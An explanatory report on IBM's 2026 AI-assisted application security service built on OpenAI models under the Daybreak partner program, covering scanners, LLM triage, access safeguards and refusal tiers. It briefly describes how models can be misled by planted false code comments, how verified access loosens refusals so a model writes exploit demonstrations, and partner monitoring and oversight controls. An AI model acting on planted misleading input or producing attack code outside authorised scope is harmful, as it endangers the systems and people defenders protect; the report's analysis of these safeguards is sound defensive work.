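# IBM's entry into OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program and its application security service (June 2026)

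## Background: software flaws and how companies look for them

Application security is the work of finding and fixing flaws in the programs an organization builds or runs. Companies do much of it with automatic scanners, which tend to report far more problems than exist, and with people who review the reports. In June 2026 IBM launched a service that gives part of this work to AI models from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. IBM Consulting, which sells advice and technical services to other companies, provides the service. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that sells supported versions of open-source software, is relevant because so much of the code that needs fixing is open source.

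### What a vulnerability is, and who has to fix it

*Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. A bug that makes a shop's program round prices wrongly is a vulnerability only if someone can use it to read, change or block something the owner meant to protect. In SQL injection, a common case, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command without cleaning it first, which lets the visitor add their own commands. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some piece of data.

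Software can be vulnerable because of flawed code, bad security settings or mistaken assumptions about what can be trusted, according to *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of NIST's guidance for software producers. A server that accepts any request from inside the office network may have no coding errors, but an intruder who gets into that network can still exploit it.

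Almost all large applications contain code their owners didn't write. Developers build on open-source components, software that anyone may use and that outside projects maintain. In an older edition of Synopsys' *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis Report*, 77% of the code examined was open source. For the 2026 edition, Black Duck, a software security company, audited 947 commercial codebases and found an average of 581 open-source vulnerabilities per codebase. The average was 280 a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software*, which also notes that a few applications with tens of thousands of findings raise the average. These counts also don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could reach in a given application.

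Responsibility for fixing a flaw also depends on whether the code is the company's own or open source. A company is fully responsible for its own code, since its developers wrote the flaw and can change the source as soon as they know about it. For an open-source component, the maintainer normally provides the fix, and the company has to notice the new version, test it and install it. Companies are bad at this. Only 7% of the components in Black Duck's audit were the latest version. Sometimes there is no fix to install because the component may no longer have a maintainer; 93% of the codebases audited contained components that had seen no development in two years. The company can then maintain a private copy itself, rebuild its application without the component, or accept the risk. IBM (2026) presents Project Lightwell, a joint effort with Red Hat, as a way to patch and manage open-source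 components.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix any vulnerabilities they find in open-source components of their products, as well as report them to the components' maintainers. These duties are in Article 13, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces on its page *CHAPTER II*. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the duties to report actively exploited flaws apply from 11 September 2026.

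### How code scanning works

Traditional code scanning, or static analysis, examines a program's code without running it. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 such tools from the research literature. The most common technique, used by 169 of them, traces how data flows through a program. The tool marks where outside data enters, such as a web form, and where that data could do harm, such as a database query. It then follows the routes from one to the other and raises an alert if nothing along a route cleans or checks the data. A simpler technique, used by 40 of the tools, looks for known bad patterns, such as a call to a function with a history of security problems.

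Commercial and open-source scanners apply the same ideas in different ways. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes three widely used scanners. Semgrep matches patterns against the structure of source files and does some data tracing within a single file. CodeQL turns the whole program into a database and runs queries on it. Infer works out a logical summary of each procedure and combines the summaries to look for errors such as unsafe memory use.

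These methods work best on flaws with a recognizable form. The surveyed tools mostly detect injection errors, memory errors and leaks of sensitive data, and the average tool covers fewer than three kinds of weakness. They rarely cover insecure design or bad configuration, and they largely miss code that a program generates while it runs, because they scan the program without running it. Some mistakes are also hard to capture in a general rule. For example, an online shop may let one customer open another customer's invoices because nobody wrote a check to prevent it, even though every line of the code looks normal.

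False positives, or alerts about vulnerabilities that do not exist, have a related cause. A scanner has to approximate what the program would do, and designers who do not want to miss anything let it err on the side of reporting. Hermann and colleagues describe a tool that treats an entire array as unsafe once it contains one untrusted value. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes another typical case, in which the program checks a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) in one function and uses it in another. A tool that does not connect the two reports a missing check.

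*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the scanner that the Chinese technology company Tencent runs on its advertising software. Of 433 alerts that had been settled as real or false, 328 (76%) were false. The researchers estimated that the true rate was above 90%, because they had to leave out many false alarms whose surrounding code was missing. Developers told them that one alert takes about ten minutes to inspect, and up to twenty if a colleague checks the verdict.

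Other studies measure both recall, the share of real flaws that a scanner finds, and precision, the share of its alerts that are real. Their results vary widely. In *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL found 20% of 130 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, at an average precision of about 5%. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), the same tool found 34% of the flaws in AI-generated code samples, and 67% of its alerts were right. *QLCoder* ran the tool on entire code repositories, while the other study judged each sample against one type of weakness chosen beforehand. A scanner therefore has no single false-positive rate, and a vendor who quotes one should also say what code it was measured on.

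In a harsher test, Tang and colleagues ran versions of the three scanners on 20,000 cases of C and C++ code, half of them vulnerable and half already fixed, to see whether the vulnerable code drew more alerts. Every configuration scored between 0.495 and 0.526 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. The scoring partly explains this, because an alert anywhere in the changed files counted, and a fix may change only a few lines of a file that triggers other alerts anyway. Even so, the results suggest that a scan with few or no alerts is weak evidence that code is safe.

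AI-written code may make matters worse. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 62% and 87% of working programs written by language models failed at least one security test, and that scanners flagged only about 4% to 6% of those insecure programs. Recall was 80% or more on a different set of tasks, which the researchers chose because scanners do flag the solutions.

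*ZeroFalse* (2025) describes how too many false alarms also lead teams to ignore alerts, including valid ones, so real flaws stay in the software.

### What changes when a language model reads the code

A pattern matcher compares code with a description written in advance. A large language model, trained on a great deal of code and ordinary text, can use clues that no rule covers, such as what a function's name suggests about its purpose, or whether a comment contradicts the line below it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on systems that build on this ability. In the review, an agent is a model that works in a loop: it looks at code or a tool's output, chooses an action such as opening another file or running a test, and uses the result to decide on the next step.

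Human analysts work in much the same way, and *DREA* (2026), a research system for Python projects, automates the process. One model proposes what might be wrong and directs a search for evidence through the whole repository, and the proposal changes as evidence comes in. In the pointer example above, such a system could open the function that contains the check and drop the alert.

The two approaches overlap, since many agents use ordinary scanners as tools. Flexible models can still be unreliable. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that several models missed more real flaws when given a false note that the code contained the necessary check. Nie and colleagues, who reviewed papers through March 2026, conclude that the field has built agents that can act before building agents with firm limits on their authority or behavior that others can audit.

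### From a suspected flaw to a fixed one

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* includes practices for responding to vulnerabilities, which Rolling Thunder Security summarizes as identifying and confirming them, assessing and prioritizing them, and remediating them. It helps to separate identifying from confirming, which gives four stages: finding, validating, prioritizing and remediating.

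Finding produces suspects. A scanner's alert is one, and so is a model's remark that a function looks unsafe.

Validation determines whether a suspected flaw is real and whether an attacker could reach it. Security teams often speak of triage, which *SastBench* (2026) defines as telling true vulnerabilities from false alarms. Reachability is harder to establish. For example, a database query may handle its input carelessly but sit in a part of the program that no outside input reaches. Only 11.8% of the papers that Hermann and colleagues reviewed claimed to have found an exploitable vulnerability. Many of the others may never have tried to show exploitability, so the figure is a better indication of how researchers test their tools than of how many findings were harmless.

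Prioritizing means deciding which confirmed flaws to fix first. A moderate flaw on a public login page will usually come before a serious one in a tool that three employees use. Remediation means writing the fix, checking that it breaks nothing, and installing it in the running software. If a patch waits four months for a maintenance window, the software remains vulnerable during that time.

Speeding up one stage can simply move the backlog to the next. If a company confirms twice as many flaws but has the same number of developers to fix them, its list of unfixed flaws grows, though the list may be better ordered. This matters for any claim about speed, including IBM's. In its announcement, IBM promises to help clients "identify and validate" vulnerabilities faster, but the vulnerabilities must still be fixed afterward.

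### A worked example of validation

The figures in this example are invented. A scanner raises 1,000 alerts about a company's software, and 50 of them are real. The company adds a validation step, which might be an AI model, that leaves 45 real alerts and 45 false ones for a person to read. The reading times assume ten minutes per alert, as at Tencent.

| | Without validation | With validation |
|---|---|---|
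| Alerts that people read | 1,000 | 90 |
| Real flaws among them | 50 | 45 |
| Share that is real | 5% | 50% |
| Reading time | about 167 hours | 15 hours |
| Real flaws discarded unread | 0 | 5 |

The filter saves the reviewers about 152 hours, but the company misses five real flaws, or one for every 30 hours saved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many alerts the reviewers would otherwise have read. A team that would have read all 1,000 carefully finds five fewer flaws with the filter. A team with only 15 hours could read 90 alerts without the filter, picked more or less at random, and could expect to find four or five real flaws among them. With the filter, it finds 45 in the same time. Most security teams are probably closer to the second case, which is why validation is so attractive. The seriousness of the missed flaws also matters, but the table doesn't show it, and one of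 the five could be the worst of the fifty.

In the Tencent study, Du and colleagues tested a method that combines static analysis with a language model, running it with four different models on the 433 alerts. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it removed 98% of the false alarms but also 25% of the real bugs, or about 26 of 105. With Claude Opus 4, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, it removed 94% of the false alarms and lost about 13 real bugs. With the other two models, the number of real bugs lost fell between these figures, and the stricter of the two lost more. Models have improved a good deal since, but the researchers left out the alerts on which Tencent's own reviewers could not agree, and a filter would presumably struggle most with those.

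At Tencent, a second reviewer checks any alert that a developer dismisses as false, a safeguard the invented company lacks. If an automatic filter dismisses alerts and nobody checks a sample of the dismissed ones, the company cannot know whether it is losing five real flaws or twenty-five.

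## What IBM announced on June 22, 2026

IBM announced in a press release that it had joined the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, through which OpenAI lets security companies use its models in their products and services, and had launched an application security service that uses those models. It issued the release through PR Newswire at 4:28 p.m. New York time on June 22, shortly after the stock market closed. The Australian Associated Press site has a copy dated June 23, probably because it was already that morning in Australia, but IBM made only one announcement. The copy of IBM's statement is otherwise the same, and the agency labels it as third-party content.

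Most public information about the service comes from this press release, so its exact wording matters more than usual.

### The service as IBM describes it

The service runs on IBM Consulting Advantage, the AI platform that IBM's consultants use to deliver their work. A "security harness" on that platform connects the client's applications to the AI. In AI, a harness is generally the software around a model that controls the model's input, gives it tools such as file search, carries out its permitted actions and blocks the rest. IBM doesn't define the term in the release and describes the connection only as "controlled, secured and governed". That wording commits IBM to some kind of controls, but a client would still have to ask who approves the model's actions, whether there is a log of everything the model has read, and who can stop a run.

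The harness operates "within the client's environment", which could mean the client's own servers or its account with a cloud provider. The model may run elsewhere, with the harness sending it pieces of code over the internet, and IBM's statement would still be true. Mark Hughes, who heads cybersecurity services at IBM Consulting, comes closer to placing the AI itself with the client when he refers to capabilities "which we deploy within our clients' environments", but a client can also reach a "capability" over a network connection. Techzine's *IBM Partners with OpenAI to Offer a Service to Prevent Software Leaks* takes IBM to mean that the analysis happens inside the customer's own systems. That may be right, but a bank that forbids sending source code outside would want that guaranteed in the contract.

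The firmest promise in the release is read-only access to code repositories, where developers keep a program's code and the history of its changes. A model that makes an error or is manipulated by an attacker can't use this access to change the client's code. Read-only access doesn't prevent copying, since software that can read a file can also send it elsewhere unless something blocks the connection. The service also can't install its own fixes, so the client's developers, or someone else the client hires, must do that.

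"Bounded execution" is harder to interpret. It may mean that IBM limits which commands the AI agent can run, on which machines and for how long. It may also mean that the service runs parts of the client's application in a sealed-off test area. The difference matters for validation because a system that only reads code must infer whether an attacker could reach a flaw, rather than test it by running the code. eWeek's *IBM Taps OpenAI Models to Help Enterprises Find Exploitable Software Flaws* (2026) describes read-only access and bounded execution together as a way to analyze code without being able to alter it, which explains the read-only access but not the execution.

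According to IBM, the AI assesses the application's code and prioritizes the areas most likely to contain flaws and "exploitable paths", or routes an attacker could use to exploit a flaw. Security teams usually rank confirmed flaws, but this service ranks parts of the code to examine. That makes sense for a large application, because a frontier model takes time and money to read every line closely. However, a serious flaw in a low-ranked part of the program may never get a close look. IBM doesn't say whether the service eventually covers the whole application. ERP Today's *IBM Brings OpenAI Cyber Models into Enterprise AppSec Workflows* describes the service as identifying the likely areas and then prioritizing the exploitable paths. That would give the client a ranked list of attack routes, whereas IBM claims only that the AI ranks areas of the code.

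IBM uses the word "validate" twice about the service without explaining it. Validation could mean anything from a model rechecking and confirming its own finding to IBM staff showing, on a test copy of the application, that an attacker could use the flaw. These two procedures would have very different error rates. The Next Web's *IBM joins OpenAI’s cyber program to bring frontier AI into enterprise security* takes the word to mean checking that a weakness is "genuinely exploitable", and eWeek reads it in much the same way. They are probably right about what IBM intends, since IBM uses similar language on its service page, but it is still unclear what counts as proof.

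Two other phrases are less definite than they sound. IBM promises to find and validate flaws with "greater speed, and precision", but doesn't say greater than what. It gives no figure for precision, so it may be using the word in its everyday sense rather than as the measure researchers apply to scanners. IBM also says that the service "can go beyond traditional code scanning", which could mean that it replaces the client's existing scanner or that it adds a second layer that works through the scanner's alerts.

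The service is managed, so IBM's staff operate it and the client receives the results. *Daybreak Defense Network*, OpenAI's page for partners, describes this type of partnership similarly, with the partner's trained staff staying "hands-on-keyboard". Clients can start with "focused evaluations of key applications", which is sensible because a company could pick a program that its own security team knows well and compare the findings before it pays for more. IBM doesn't say how long an evaluation takes, who chooses the applications or what the client gets at the end.

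After that, clients can move on to "continuous monitoring", in which IBM reassesses the risk as code changes and new threats emerge. New threats matter because even unchanged code can become more dangerous when someone discovers a new way to attack it. "Continuous" could mean after every change, every night or every month. Techzine reports that the service re-evaluates risks as soon as the software changes, but IBM did not promise this.

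### The arguments from IBM and OpenAI

Hughes argues that attackers already use AI to probe for weaknesses and exploit them "at machine speed", so defenders need the same advantage, along with the security and control that large companies require. IBM offers no evidence in the release for the claim about attackers.

Even if the claim is true, speed helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker who finds one usable flaw can exploit it the same day, while a defender still has to repair it, and the service as IBM described it in June doesn't make repairs. Hughes promises only that it will "surface the most relevant risks faster" and help clients act with confidence. The argument is strongest for a company whose main problem is not knowing where its flaws are.

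Hughes also says the partner program "expands our access to a broader set of advanced AI capabilities". This suggests that IBM is adding OpenAI's models to others it already uses.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, argues that security is "central to realizing the benefits of advanced AI", that frontier models can speed up defensive work, and that better security then helps companies and governments deploy AI with the trust, controls and compliance they need. This is a case for the partner program as a whole. Stuckey calls IBM an AI pioneer but doesn't mention its new service. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells both the models that defenders would use and the AI that companies would then feel safer adopting.

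### What was available and what was planned

IBM said the service was "available today", which means IBM was ready to take on clients from June 22. This doesn't show that any client had used the service by then, and a managed service of this kind can't start until IBM has a contract and access to the client's code.

The announcement also included plans. IBM says further integrations will follow under the partner program, but doesn't say what it will integrate or when. It says Project Lightwell, the open-source effort with Red Hat, "will use" OpenAI's cyber capabilities alongside other frontier models. IBM also says that it is helping to define standards for safeguards, together with OpenAI and other partners, but it doesn't name any standard or any body drafting one.

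In a disclaimer near the end of the release, IBM says that statements about the two companies' future direction "represent goals and objectives only" and that the companies may change or withdraw them without notice. Technology companies routinely add such wording, so it doesn't suggest that IBM doubts its plans, but a client shouldn't buy the service for an integration that doesn't exist yet. The disclaimer doesn't apply to IBM's claims about the service as it stood that day, including the read-only access and the harness inside the client's environment. Continuous monitoring is also one of these present claims, because IBM says that clients "can" expand to it and doesn't describe it as a future feature.

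### What IBM left out, and what it has published since

The release contains no product name, price, model version, client or error rate. IBM also doesn't say where the model runs, whether any code leaves the client's systems, or who is liable if the service misses a flaw.

Some of these gaps are normal, since companies rarely put liability terms in a press release and consulting firms often set prices client by client. IBM may well answer most of these questions in its contracts. The missing error rates are more serious, because IBM could publish them without naming a client, and without them nobody outside IBM can tell whether the claim of "greater precision" is true. Useful figures would cover both false alarms and missed flaws, since a filter like those in the Tencent study can reduce false alarms but miss more real flaws.

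The fullest later description is on IBM's *Application security services*, an undated page that was still online on November 10, 2026. There IBM capitalizes the harness's name and lists more abilities. IBM says the harness uncovers new vulnerabilities and "chains" that conventional scanners miss, verifies what is "truly exploitable" and recommends fixes backed by evidence. A chain is a series of weaknesses, each perhaps minor, that an attacker can combine into a serious attack. Recommending fixes goes further than the June release, in which IBM mentions remediation only in connection with Lightwell. The harness could do this with read-only access, since the client's developers would still make the changes.

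This wording was online by June 21, the day before the announcement. IBM may have prepared the page for the launch, or the harness may be older than the OpenAI partnership. The page doesn't mention OpenAI, only a "frontier-model security assessment capability". IBM's *Cybersecurity services* page, as it stood on November 7, calls the security edition of IBM Consulting Advantage "vendor-agnostic", meaning it isn't tied to one supplier's technology. So the harness can probably work with models from several companies. A client who wants an OpenAI model should ask for it by name, and test results for any particular model are little help in judging the service unless IBM is using that model.

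On August 13, IBM and OpenAI announced a wider partnership. IBM (2026) said that it was building OpenAI models "like GPT-5.6" into IBM Consulting Advantage, along with ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding product, Codex. It also planned to combine OpenAI's technology with IBM Autonomous Security, a service in which several AI agents coordinate the response to threats. The mention of GPT-5.6 is the closest IBM has come to naming a model for the application security service, but IBM is adding GPT-5.6 for all kinds of consulting work, including finance and procurement, and didn't say that the security service uses it. IBM also reported no results from the service's first seven weeks.

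IBM's other pages add little. The September 28 version of its *OpenAI consulting services* page describes security consulting, managed security, threat intelligence and incident response in general terms. On September 27, IBM listed application security as one of five areas in its CyberDefend range of services, without mentioning OpenAI. On December 2, OpenAI's partner page described what sixteen security companies do with its models, and IBM wasn't one of them. IBM may still be an active partner, but there is no OpenAI account of the service to compare with IBM's.

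| Missing from the June 22 release | On IBM's later pages, with dates in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Product name | None; IBM refers to a "Security Harness" (November 10) |
| Price | Nothing |
| Model version | IBM names GPT-5.6 for its consulting platform in general (August 13) |
| Clients | None for this service |
| Error rates | None for this service |
| Where the model runs | IBM places the "assessment capability" inside the client's environment (November 10) |
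| Whether code leaves the client's systems | Nothing |
| Liability for missed flaws | Nothing |

IBM has published two figures that a reader could easily mistake for results of the new service. In a demonstration, IBM says, a separate product called Concert Protect reduced more than 5,700 scanner findings to 12 that were proven exploitable. That is a reduction of more than 99%, but it means little without a count of the real flaws among the findings it set aside. In a case study on its cybersecurity services page, IBM also says it helped the financial group Credicorp cut "non-actionable" alerts by 85%. That project centralized Credicorp's security operations and automated its response to threats, and IBM doesn't present it as an example of checking application code with OpenAI's models.

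### How investors and the press responded

IBM's shares rose 3.6% in after-hours trading on June 22, according to Reuters' *IBM partners with OpenAI on enterprise security AI* (2026). The announcement is a likely cause given the timing, though Reuters doesn't attribute the rise to it.

The next day's rise is harder to interpret. International Business Times' *IBM Stock Jumps 4.7% on OpenAI Cybersecurity Deal* (2026) reports a gain of 4.74%, to $264.45, and credits the OpenAI deal and President Trump's executive orders on quantum computing, a field in which IBM is a major company. TheStreet (2026) adds a third cause, JPMorgan's favorable view of IBM's software margins, and notes that the AI news had "no disclosed revenue behind it". The shares had also been moving sharply for weeks, and even after the gain they were about a fifth below their June 2 record of $332.46. Investors may have liked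 the deal, but they had no more information than anyone else about how well the service finds flaws.

Press coverage mostly restated the release. CNA's *IBM partners with OpenAI on enterprise security AI* republishes the Reuters story, and Verdict paraphrases IBM and quotes Stuckey. Quartz (2026) adds market background, including GPT-5.4-Cyber, an OpenAI model variant with fewer restrictions on legitimate security work, and Anthropic's competing Project Glasswing. It doesn't say that IBM's service uses GPT-5.4-Cyber.

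Where the coverage went further than IBM's release, it mostly made IBM's claims firmer. eWeek describes the service as quicker and more accurate than traditional tools, and says that its checks aim to reduce the large number of false positives. IBM doesn't mention false positives in the release. Good validation would naturally reduce them, so the inference is reasonable, but a reader could think that IBM had promised it.

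Reuters seems to have misread IBM's statement that it launched the service "building on the recently announced Project Lightwell". The phrase can simply mean that one initiative followed the other, but Reuters reported that the service "is built on" Lightwell, and Quartz described Lightwell as "underpinning" it. In the rest of the release, IBM describes the two separately. The service examines a client's applications through IBM Consulting Advantage, while Lightwell is an effort to patch and manage open-source code. A client who relied on the Reuters report might expect the service to include Lightwell's engineers and patches, which IBM never said it would.

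Reuters, The Next Web, eWeek and Quartz gave no price for the service, named no client, reported no tests of it, and quoted no one outside IBM and OpenAI about it.

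## Who may use OpenAI's models under the partner program

In May 2026, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a program that gives approved defenders access to its cyber capabilities. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes the program as a competitor to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives its clients access to an unreleased model for cyber defense.

The partner program followed on June 22, the day of IBM's announcement. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), participating security companies can use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber in the products and services they sell. Their customers benefit from the model, but only the partners can access it directly. For example, a bank that hires IBM can receive a list of flaws the model found but can't use IBM's access to query the model.

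### What Trusted Access for Cyber changes

Defenders who want to prove that a flaw is real often have to make the same requests as attackers, so AI models tend to refuse both. OpenAI trains its models to decline some of these requests, and separate software screens them and can block one before the model answers. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It loosens the screening for users whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked.

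OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of a published flaw in widely used web software. With Trusted Access, it wrote the demonstration and a vulnerable server to try it on, but still refused to aim the attack at a live internet address. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted that request. Trusted Access still prohibits stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

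IBM needed the partner program because ordinary Trusted Access is for a company's internal work. In mid-June, OpenAI told applicants that they couldn't resell it, embed it in a product or extend it to outside customers. OpenAI's standard contract terms also forbid customers to share or sell the capabilities without written consent. The partner program is presumably how OpenAI gives that consent, but OpenAI has published only a summary of what partners may do.

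Under the June terms, IBM's service probably used GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access at first, unless IBM had a separate arrangement. OpenAI offered that model to partners, and on the same day released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders it had verified for specialized work.

### The first partners and the two routes

OpenAI listed 28 companies on June 22. Seven are large consulting or professional services firms: Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, EY, IBM, KPMG and PwC. NCC Group, SpecterOps and GuidePoint Security are smaller specialists in security advice and testing. Most of the rest sell security products, including network protection (Cloudflare, Fortinet and Zscaler), software that detects intruders (CrowdStrike and SentinelOne), login management (Okta) and vulnerability tracking (Tenable).

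OpenAI gives partners two ways to use its models. In a product integration, the partner builds the model into software its customers already use and limits what the model can do and what the customer sees. The security company TrendAI, for example, says in a statement on the August version of OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* that its customers get faster threat analysis without dealing with the model directly. The other option is a managed service, which the partner's own staff run.

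IBM's offer, which it calls a "managed, enterprise-ready service", mostly matches the managed service route. But IBM's harness runs in the client's environment, much as a product would, and continuous monitoring may not need a consultant to start every scan. OpenAI hasn't said which route it assigned to IBM.

Who could misuse the model depends on whether customers get it through an integrated product or a managed service. In an integrated product, the customer's employees give the model instructions, so the vendor has to foresee how they might misuse it and block that in the software. In a managed service, they never instruct the model, and the main risk is the partner's own staff, whom the partner can train and supervise.

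### From application to launch

A company applies to become a partner by submitting an interest form, which OpenAI reviews. If the company's planned use is "a good fit", OpenAI contacts it to begin discussions. The two then build and test the product or service and its safeguards together, with help from OpenAI engineers who specialize in cyber deployments, before the partner launches it to customers. OpenAI says that applying does not guarantee a place in the program, access to a model, or a launch date.

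OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a good fit. In April it promised "clear, objective criteria" for deciding who gets advanced capabilities, and the partner page falls short of that. The rules for ordinary Daybreak applicants are a little more specific. OpenAI may ask them about their organization, its security skills and the work they plan to do. It weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor probably favors large suppliers like IBM, because they have the most customers.

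IBM had a service ready on the day the program opened, so it must have done at least some of the building and testing beforehand. Neither company has described that work or what OpenAI required before letting IBM launch.

### Which safeguards are required

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that safeguards for partners "can include" identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. So a partner could meet that description with two of these five safeguards.

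OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) is firmer. It covers everyone with Daybreak access, including partners, who get their models through the same access system. OpenAI says it controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved use and legal attestations, which are signed statements about who the user is and what they will do. It recommends other precautions but does not require them.

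| Safeguard | For partners specifically | For Daybreak access in general |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | "Can" apply | Required |
| Defined testing scopes | "Can" apply | Required as limits on approved use; recommended as technical limits on each system and action |
| Logging | "Can" apply | Not listed |
| Monitoring | "Can" apply | Required as a control on access; extra monitoring recommended for riskier work |
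| Human oversight | "Can" apply | Recommended for riskier work |

Identity verification for individuals is fairly strict. According to Biometric Update, it includes a government ID check and signals such as the condition of the person's device. Organizations go through their own process, in which the applicant also shows a government ID and gives basic company details. These checks confirm IBM's identity, but not that its client owns the code it wants examined, which IBM has to check for itself.

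Login rules also differ. Individual members need a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Organizations go through a separate onboarding process at OpenAI, and in May OpenAI allowed them simply to attest that their existing login system resists phishing.

A defined testing scope lists the systems and actions that the client has authorized. For IBM's service, this could be three named code repositories and one test server. Logging would record what the model read and did, so that IBM or the client could investigate any problems later. OpenAI doesn't list logging as a general requirement, so a client should put it in its contract with IBM. The expectation of human oversight is slightly firmer than the table suggests, because OpenAI also says that partners set the boundaries of each engagement with the customer, review the findings and apply their expertise before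 anyone acts on them. However, OpenAI is only describing how partners work, and it doesn't say what happens if a partner skips the review.

The standard Trusted Access contract has stronger penalties. The customer may give access only to staff who need it, must report suspected misuse immediately, and must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on liability, if a third party brings a claim over a breach. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. IBM's contract may differ, but if it contains a similar clause, OpenAI could interrupt IBM's service even if the client has done nothing wrong.

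Trusted Access also doesn't include Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI keeps no copy of what a customer sends. Companies have to arrange that separately, and in April OpenAI warned that it might limit Zero Data Retention for its more permissive models because it wants to see how people use them. A client whose code reaches OpenAI's servers should ask IBM what OpenAI keeps and for how long.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

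On August 10, OpenAI reorganized Daybreak into two tiers, and partners can get either, depending on their work. Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models, at first GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level screening of security requests. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for work such as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI trained specifically for security, at first GPT-5.6-Cyber. It permits advanced vulnerability research, tests of whether a flaw is exploitable, and red teaming, in which authorized testers act as attackers.

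Even without the screening, the model in Blue refuses most requests involving advanced attack techniques. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% in Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% in Red. OpenAI designed the test to measure refusals, so the results show what each tier permits but are weak evidence of how well either model finds flaws. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* nevertheless presents them as evidence that GPT-5.6-Cyber is far more capable.

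IBM hasn't said which tier it uses. Its June release came before the tiers existed, and when IBM mentioned Daybreak and GPT-5.6 on August 13, it didn't mention the Blue or Red tier. Among other partners, Cisco says it is evaluating both tiers for its scanners, and The Stack reports that Palo Alto Networks announced a service using GPT-5.6-Cyber.

IBM's description of its service doesn't make clear which tier it uses either. Blue covers reading an application's code and ranking the riskiest parts. If IBM validates a flaw by building a working attack and running it on a test copy, it would more likely need Red. A client could learn a good deal about what IBM means by "validate" by asking which tier IBM uses.

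The client should also ask which model the partner uses, because what each tier allows now depends on the model. As of November 30, Blue access reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but reducing them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval. A partner with only Blue access therefore had to choose between OpenAI's newer models with ordinary refusals and older ones that refused fewer requests. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model, required another approval in addition to Red. OpenAI wrote these rules for direct customers, and partners may have negotiated others.

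### IBM's place in the Daybreak Defense Network

By September 3 OpenAI was calling its partner network the Daybreak Defense Network. The network includes more than 35 products and partner-operated services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The partner page now also uses the new name, but the two routes and the steps for joining have not changed.

OpenAI named IBM as a partner on June 22 and again on August 10. The August partner page listed IBM and Red Hat separately and included a statement from IBM that the program would help organizations find vulnerabilities quickly and understand the most critical attack scenarios.

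IBM's absence from the examples on the December version of the page is weak evidence about its status. Only half of the original 28 partners had an entry, and none of the seven big consulting and professional services firms did. OpenAI seems to have chosen mostly companies with a named product. Neither OpenAI nor IBM has published anything suggesting that IBM left the program.

### The case for working through partners

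OpenAI's main argument is that partners can bring its models to more companies. Most companies can't build and run their own AI security program, but many already pay a security supplier that knows their systems. If OpenAI gives the model to that supplier, the customer gets some of the benefit without hiring anyone. Lawfare makes a related argument about restricted models in general, comparing the restrictions to a pandemic lockdown. It argues that giving a few defenders early access gains time, but that the time is wasted unless someone turns the models into usable tools and distributes them widely. This supports using intermediaries, although Lawfare has in mind a much larger effort, on the scale of the US vaccine program.

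The other argument is oversight. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in April to rely less on restricting what its models do and more on checking who uses them. Checking a few dozen partners is easier than checking all of their customers, and the partners employ people who can tell a sensible request from a suspicious one.

However, OpenAI acknowledged in April that it may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose of a request when customers reach its models through another company's platform. OpenAI can check IBM and monitor how IBM's account uses the model, but it may not know which client a piece of code belongs to or whether the client had the right to submit it. Working through partners improves oversight only if the partners check these things well, and OpenAI hasn't published results showing whether they do.

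### Objections to gated access

Critics worry that a few AI companies now decide who can compete in security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organizations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get its restricted model. The Stack argues that access controls are creating "a segregated market for security tools", in which only chosen vendors can sell the most advanced features. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from patching and resilience.

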